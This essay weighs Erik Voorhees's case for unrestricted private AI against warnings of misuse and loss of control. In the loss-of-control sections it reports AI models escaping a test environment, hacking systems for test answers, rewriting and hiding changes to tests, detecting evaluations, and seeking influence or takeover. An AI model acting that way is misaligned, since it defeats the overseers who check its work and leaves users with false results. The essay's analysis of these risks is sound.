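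The competition of ideas that Voorhees trusts also works less well in a private chat, where the user may hear only the AI's view. In July 2026 Techdirt described four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded more effectively than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, and raised more money for charity than the canvassers. The experiments did not test whether AI can talk vulnerable people into harming themselves, but they make it harder to think of a model as a passive tool.

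### Tailored help

A model can find the mistakes in a person's plan and answer follow-up questions, whereas a pencil adds nothing to what its user knows and a traditional search engine points to pages that other people wrote. McHugh contrasts this with *Hit Man*, a manual that could not adapt to its reader. A murderer followed its instructions in 1993, and the victims' families sued the publisher, which settled. She also reports that in 2026 someone in the United States built a bomb with ChatGPT's help.

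The law already makes a similar distinction between a person who explains in general how robberies happen and one who knows which bank you plan to rob and coaches you through it. Tone accepts the distinction but doubts that it makes AI developers liable, because they cannot foresee what each user will do. That is a fair point about damages but a weaker objection to safety restrictions, since a developer can train a model to refuse help with bombs without foreseeing which users would build one.

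The search-engine comparison holds when a model only repeats what a quick search would find, and refusing then protects almost nobody. The case for a restriction gets stronger the more the model adds beyond that, but reports of individual crimes rarely show how much it added.

Monitoring users is a less reliable protection. In February 2026 a teenager in Canada shot and killed eight people and wounded 25. About a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier suggested reporting the shooter's conversations to the police, according to McHugh, but the company's leaders decided the messages did not meet their criteria. OpenAI had read private conversations and still failed to act on them, which supports some of Voorhees's suspicion of surveillance. But at a company that keeps no transcripts, employees would have had no conversations to report.

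### Agents

Voorhees hopes that agents will give individuals the power over information that large organisations now have. But agents also undermine the third step of his argument, because they can cause harm without any later act by a person. The harm may be small, as when an AI buys the wrong airline ticket, an example Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave Congress. It can also be serious, as when an OpenAI model being tested broke into other organisations' systems to find the test answers.

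Tone defends chatbot output almost as broadly as Voorhees does, but he accepts that the First Amendment may offer less protection when a lawsuit concerns what a system does rather than what it says. The same model often does both. It may write a program that breaks into a computer and leave the user to decide whether to run it, or, when working as an agent, it may run the program itself. Voorhees could concede that agents need limits and still defend unrestricted conversation, but he does not appear to have made that distinction.

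### Lawful users and the choice of censor

His best reply is that restrictions also block people with lawful purposes, and that they are only as good as the people who set them. Eugene Volokh, a constitutional scholar who filed a brief supporting Character.AI, made the first point to McHugh. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocks some harmless coding requests. Liability could have a broader effect. One tracker lists nearly 100 cases against AI developers, and Tone expects that companies facing heavy damages would block whole subjects, including ordinary questions about a bad tooth or a leaking roof.

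The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy in July 2026 on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. EFF (2026) objected that this would make the commission the judge of which answers were accurate enough. The objection illustrates the question "checked by whom?" Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt compare six jurisdictions, including China and the European Union. They credit America's speech protections and light regulation with helping AI to flourish, but warn that the Trump administration's "anti-woke" agenda and some state laws endanger that openness.

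This reply is persuasive against rules about truth and political opinion, where officials have a stake in the answer. It is much weaker against a rule that a model must not coach someone through a bombing or encourage a suicidal teenager. People of very different politics can agree on what such a rule forbids, and lawful users lose little from it. Mistaken refusals are a reason to write the rule narrowly and measure how often it blocks legitimate requests. Voorhees could also defend an unrestricted service for adults who choose it while accepting stricter limits on products that children use. That would protect most of what Venice sells, but he told Chris that he rejects the premise that there is a middle ground between free speech and ethical AI use that a central authority could determine.

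## How he answers warnings of catastrophe and loss of control

Voorhees would respond to misuse by punishing the person who does the harm. Warnings about loss of control describe a disaster with no such person to punish, so he needs a separate answer to them. He has given parts of one in interviews since 2024, usually a few sentences at a time.

### The warning

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The "it" is superintelligence, which Soares defines as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he explained why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

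His argument starts with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model is a vast set of numbers that an automatic process adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Engineers understand that process, but they can't work out from the finished numbers exactly why the model does what it does, so they have no dependable way to specify its goals or correct them afterwards.

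Soares also thinks that training a model to solve problems teaches it to get round obstacles. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise that involved stealing files from several servers, one of which the testers had forgotten to switch on. The model found a way out of the test environment, started that server and instructed it to send the file. He also cites coding models that were asked to solve a problem and instead rewrote the tests that check the answer. Some users reported that a model apologised when they complained, then did it again and hid the change.

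The step from there to extinction is more speculative. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so it would have a reason to do both. If it were much more capable than people and its goal were incompatible with their survival, they might be unable to stop it. The misbehaviour is real, but it is small, and Soares is extrapolating from it to a system that nobody has built.

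Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, has a similar worry. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he warned that training rewards AI systems for measurable results, which may differ from what people want, and that some systems might learn to seek influence for themselves. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, thinks a catastrophe could happen without any single AI seizing power. He told Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that companies that let AI make their decisions would beat companies that wait for a human. The people who handed over the most decisions would have the most money, but the AI would decide how to spend it. Krueger considers human extinction more likely than not on the present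 course.

### Whether the danger is real

Voorhees doesn't flatly deny these warnings. In a live audio discussion on X in March 2026, which AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026) transcribes, the moderator asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability a person puts on an AI catastrophe. Voorhees gave no number, saying "I don't try to calculate things I can't calculate". He said he fears AI less than the state, which "actually kills hundreds of millions of people".

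That figure has some support. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 262 million people in the twentieth century, although other scholars think his total is too high. But past killings by governments can't settle how dangerous superintelligence would be, because it would have no record until somebody built it. Voorhees is right that nobody can calculate the probability precisely. He still roughly judges it when he ranks AI below the state as a danger, and the only reason he gives is the state's history.

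He had been more dismissive the year before. "Tribes that feared fire froze in darkness," he told Chris in April 2025, and he urged people not to be the civilisation that feared machine intelligence and surrendered its future to those who want to control it. The comparison is a fair reminder that people who refuse a technology also lose its benefits, which for AI might include medicines it would have found.

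Fire is an awkward example for his purpose, however, because societies that used it also regulated it. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone. They could learn from the disaster because most of them had survived it. Soares warns of a first failure that leaves nobody alive to learn from it, which fire has never done.

In the March discussion, a speaker also compared AI to self-driving cars. The transcript doesn't label its speakers, but the context suggests this was Voorhees. The speaker said people fear self-driving cars at first, and early ones drive worse than humans, but they improve until they may be far safer. He guessed that AI systems would generally follow the same path. The comparison works for failures that engineers can see and count. A car that brakes too late in testing will probably do the same on the road, but a model that recognises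 a test may behave well only during the test. Krueger said Anthropic had been fairly sure, in a recent release, that its models could detect when they were being tested.

The same speaker added that AI might become so trustworthy that people suspend their own judgement, and that whoever could then manipulate it would have great power over them. This is close to Krueger's account of people gradually handing over their decisions, except that Krueger doesn't think a manipulator is necessary.

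### Alignment as a question of loyalty

Voorhees discusses alignment mostly as a question of whom an AI works for. The other guest in March was Illia Polosukhin of NEAR AI, whose technology Venice uses for its encrypted models. Polosukhin called much of the talk about alignment "vaporware". He argued that nobody can align a model with the whole world because people can't agree with one another, and that the only alignment he could imagine working was with one individual. Voorhees thought this point was key. He said that AIs are not yet sentient, and that until they are, "they serve a master", which may be the user, the company running the AI or the state.

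This is a useful way to think about today's chatbots. Polosukhin pointed out that a company could add one line to a model's hidden instructions, telling it to persuade users of some opinion, and so influence a billion people's daily conversations. A user would want to know about that even if the model otherwise behaved well.

But Voorhees's list of masters leaves out a possibility that worries Soares and Christiano: an AI might not reliably serve any of them. The coding models that rewrote their tests were not obeying their users, who wanted a working program, and the cheating had no obvious use to a company or a state. The o1 case is weaker evidence, since the model did fetch the file that the exercise called for, though in a way its testers hadn't imagined. The models didn't need to be sentient to act as they did in either case.

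Making the individual the master would not solve this problem. Engineers would have to use the same training methods to give a model one user's aims, and Soares says those methods can't reliably give it a company's aims. Voorhees told Chris that AI agents would operate "according to our preferences and values", which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, but he did not explain how anyone would do it.

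The notes to Unchained's *Erik Voorhees on AI Privacy, Agentic Payments and Crypto x Memecoin Mayhem* describe alignment more harshly, as "a philosophical dead end", but they don't attribute the phrase to Voorhees, who was one of several speakers. He does not appear to have discussed the technical side of alignment in public.

He came closest in March 2026, in This Week in Startups' *Is Anthropic Making the Biggest Mistake in AI History*, when he defended Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in weapons with no human in the loop. He said Anthropic did not yet know that its technology was safe enough for this, and he called its caution "eminently responsible". This concedes a good deal, because if doubt about how a model will behave is a reason to keep it out of a weapon, it is also a reason for caution about letting the model run a power grid or help train its successor,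 whether the operator is an army, a company or a private individual.

### Whether AI is inevitable

The Block titled its October 2024 interview *It doesn't matter if AI scares you, it's inevitable*, which is the best-known statement of AI's inevitability connected with Voorhees. The interview's outline also has a segment headed "AI is like Bitcoin but scarier". The Block doesn't say whether Voorhees, Baker-Taylor or the host came up with these phrases.

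But in *Erik Voorhees*, an interview published the same day, Shaughnessy (2024) quotes him as saying that "one of the biggest dangers to humanity" would be to accept that open-source AI is too dangerous and then outlaw or heavily restrict it. To fear a ban that much, he must think it could at least partly succeed. In March 2026 he went further and predicted that governments would not permit private AI as it grew, and that Europe would ban it before the United States.

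These statements suggest a better argument than the title does. Voorhees may think that restrictions can't stop AI altogether but can determine who has it. A ban would then take AI away from ordinary people and leave it with governments and a few companies.

Competition does make it hard for any one developer to stop. Krueger argues that whoever doesn't use AI becomes less powerful, and an easy target for whoever does. A company that stopped building it could likewise lose customers and investors to a rival.

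This pressure supports calling AI inevitable only in the sense that no single company can stop it. It isn't evidence of what governments could do together, which is what interests Krueger. He named his organisation Evitable, meaning "not inevitable". He would have governments pause or remove the giant AI data centers, the newest chips and the advanced methods for making them. Very few companies can make such chips. People could keep their ordinary computers and phones.

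Even this plan would not get rid of AI, because people can already run some open models at home. If governments don't prevent the systems Krueger worries about, he expects open versions to follow within roughly a year, so a late ban would leave more capable models in circulation. Removing the advanced chips would prevent much larger training runs, but it wouldn't erase the models people have downloaded, and researchers might find ways to do more with ordinary hardware. The United States and China would also have to reach an agreement and keep it. Krueger's plan might give researchers years more to work on the problem, which matters a lot if they can use the time, but he can't promise that they would solve it.

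### Monopoly as the greater danger

Voorhees is surest about the danger of concentrated power. On This Week in Startups, he said it was ironic that frontier labs talk so much about safety while missing "the most near and present danger", the mass surveillance of humanity. In the March discussion, he called government the most powerful adversary anyone might face.

Krueger shares more of this fear than Voorhees's contrast between safety and freedom suggests. He told Mattila that mass surveillance and manipulation were among the dangers he saw early on, and that a few owners of AI companies might end up with all the power. Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political intervention, replied that international limits on AI could be just as bad, because they would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business and would benefit the best-connected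 firms. He thinks those who want such powers have to show that the catastrophe is plausible, not merely imaginable.

Krueger accepts part of the criticism. When Mattila asked whether governments could simply forbid AI from making certain decisions without a human, Krueger answered that people can run AI on their own computers, so enforcing the rule would mean watching what everyone does with every computer. He called this dangerous because it would concentrate power, and he expects it would fail anyway. But he also rejects leaving everyone free to use AI as they like, since competition would then push people to rely on systems they don't trust. He would avoid both by removing the advanced hardware. Inspectors would watch chip factories and very large buildings, and would not need to read anybody's conversations.

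That is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance, but it doesn't fully answer the fear of monopoly. An army that closed everyone else's data centers and kept its own would have the control over machine intelligence that Voorhees warns about. A ban would therefore have to bind the governments that enforce it. Krueger says world leaders need to be able to trust one another not to build superintelligence in secret, and people who already distrust their own government will want to know who would check that it was complying.

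Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) takes Voorhees's suspicion seriously without dismissing the technical risk. It argues that although there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists in the years before Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance, the loss of liberty was not worth it. It warns that fear of AI can persuade people that the "good guys must win" by any means. But it also says that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and it favours training guardrails into models. Voorhees's own principle should lead him to the same conclusion, because an AI that people could no longer correct would hold the most complete monopoly.

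### Decentralisation as the remedy

Voorhees's remedy is for many people to have AI systems that they control. He told Chris that if central authorities control AI agents instead, those authorities will only become more entrenched.

Suppose a thousand people each run a copy of the same open-weight model. No owner can cut off the others or secretly change what their copies say, which limits any one owner's power. But all the copies start with the same weights. If training has left the model with a tendency to deceive its user in some rare situation, every copy has that tendency, so the owners can't get an independent second opinion from another copy.

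Different models would help more than extra copies. If each model has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw and ten people use copies of one model, there is a 1% chance that all ten copies have the flaw. If they use ten models whose flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are flawed is one in a hundred billion billion, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 1% to almost 10%. Variety therefore makes people safer if the sound models can contain a bad one, and less safe if a single bad one can do irreversible damage. In practice, the flaws would not be fully independent, because developers use much of the same data and sometimes train one model on another's outputs.

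Correcting a flaw is also harder once copies have spread. Anyone can examine an open model and publish a fix, an advantage over closed models, but nobody can make every owner install it. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that once hobbyists around the world run powerful systems on their own hardware, "there will be no shut-off button". The host, Spencer Greenberg, added that even if 90% of companies fitted such a button, the remaining 10% could be a problem.

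Strong privacy also makes failures harder to diagnose. Polosukhin said that when a request fails inside an encrypted system, his engineers can't see the prompt or the model's work, so they have to guess what went wrong. He suggested putting an AI agent inside the secure environment to watch for faults. That might be a sensible way to find a memory error, but using it to guard against a deceptive model would mean relying on a second model that people can't easily watch either.

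Venice is only a partial example of the remedy. "We are a centralized company", Voorhees said on This Week in Startups, distinguishing it from a decentralised protocol. In 2024 he vowed that Venice would never offer Claude or OpenAI's models, but by 2026 it gave customers access to both. He now describes the aim as letting people and agents use all the leading models more privately. The commercial appeal is clear from Polosukhin's complaint that everybody wants the best model, even people asking it how to cook soup.

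The change gives Venice's users more choice but doesn't make them independent of Anthropic or OpenAI, which can alter or withdraw their closed models, as Anthropic did when the June export controls arrived. Voorhees said in March that open models were catching up with closed ones and might overtake them, in which case everyone could run the best AI privately. He would welcome that, but for Leahy it would mean that the most dangerous systems were also the hardest to switch off.

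### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, comes from the cryptocurrency world and distrusts central control, as Voorhees does. But in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake our own, and he treated extinction as a serious possibility. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, without appointing a central authority to decide who deserves them. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away individual freedom.

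Better defences address a weakness in Voorhees's remedy by improving the chances that many ordinary systems could contain one dangerous one. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin also considered what to do if those defences were not enough. He preferred to start with liability rules. If those proved too weak, he suggested fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that would let it run only if several international bodies signed an approval each week. By withholding approval, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Each approval would have to cover every machine, so no government could shut down its rivals' hardware while keeping its own running.

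Voorhees would probably object to giving any officials such a switch, and a determined government might build hardware without the chip. Still, the proposal would not affect home computers or require anyone to read prompts.
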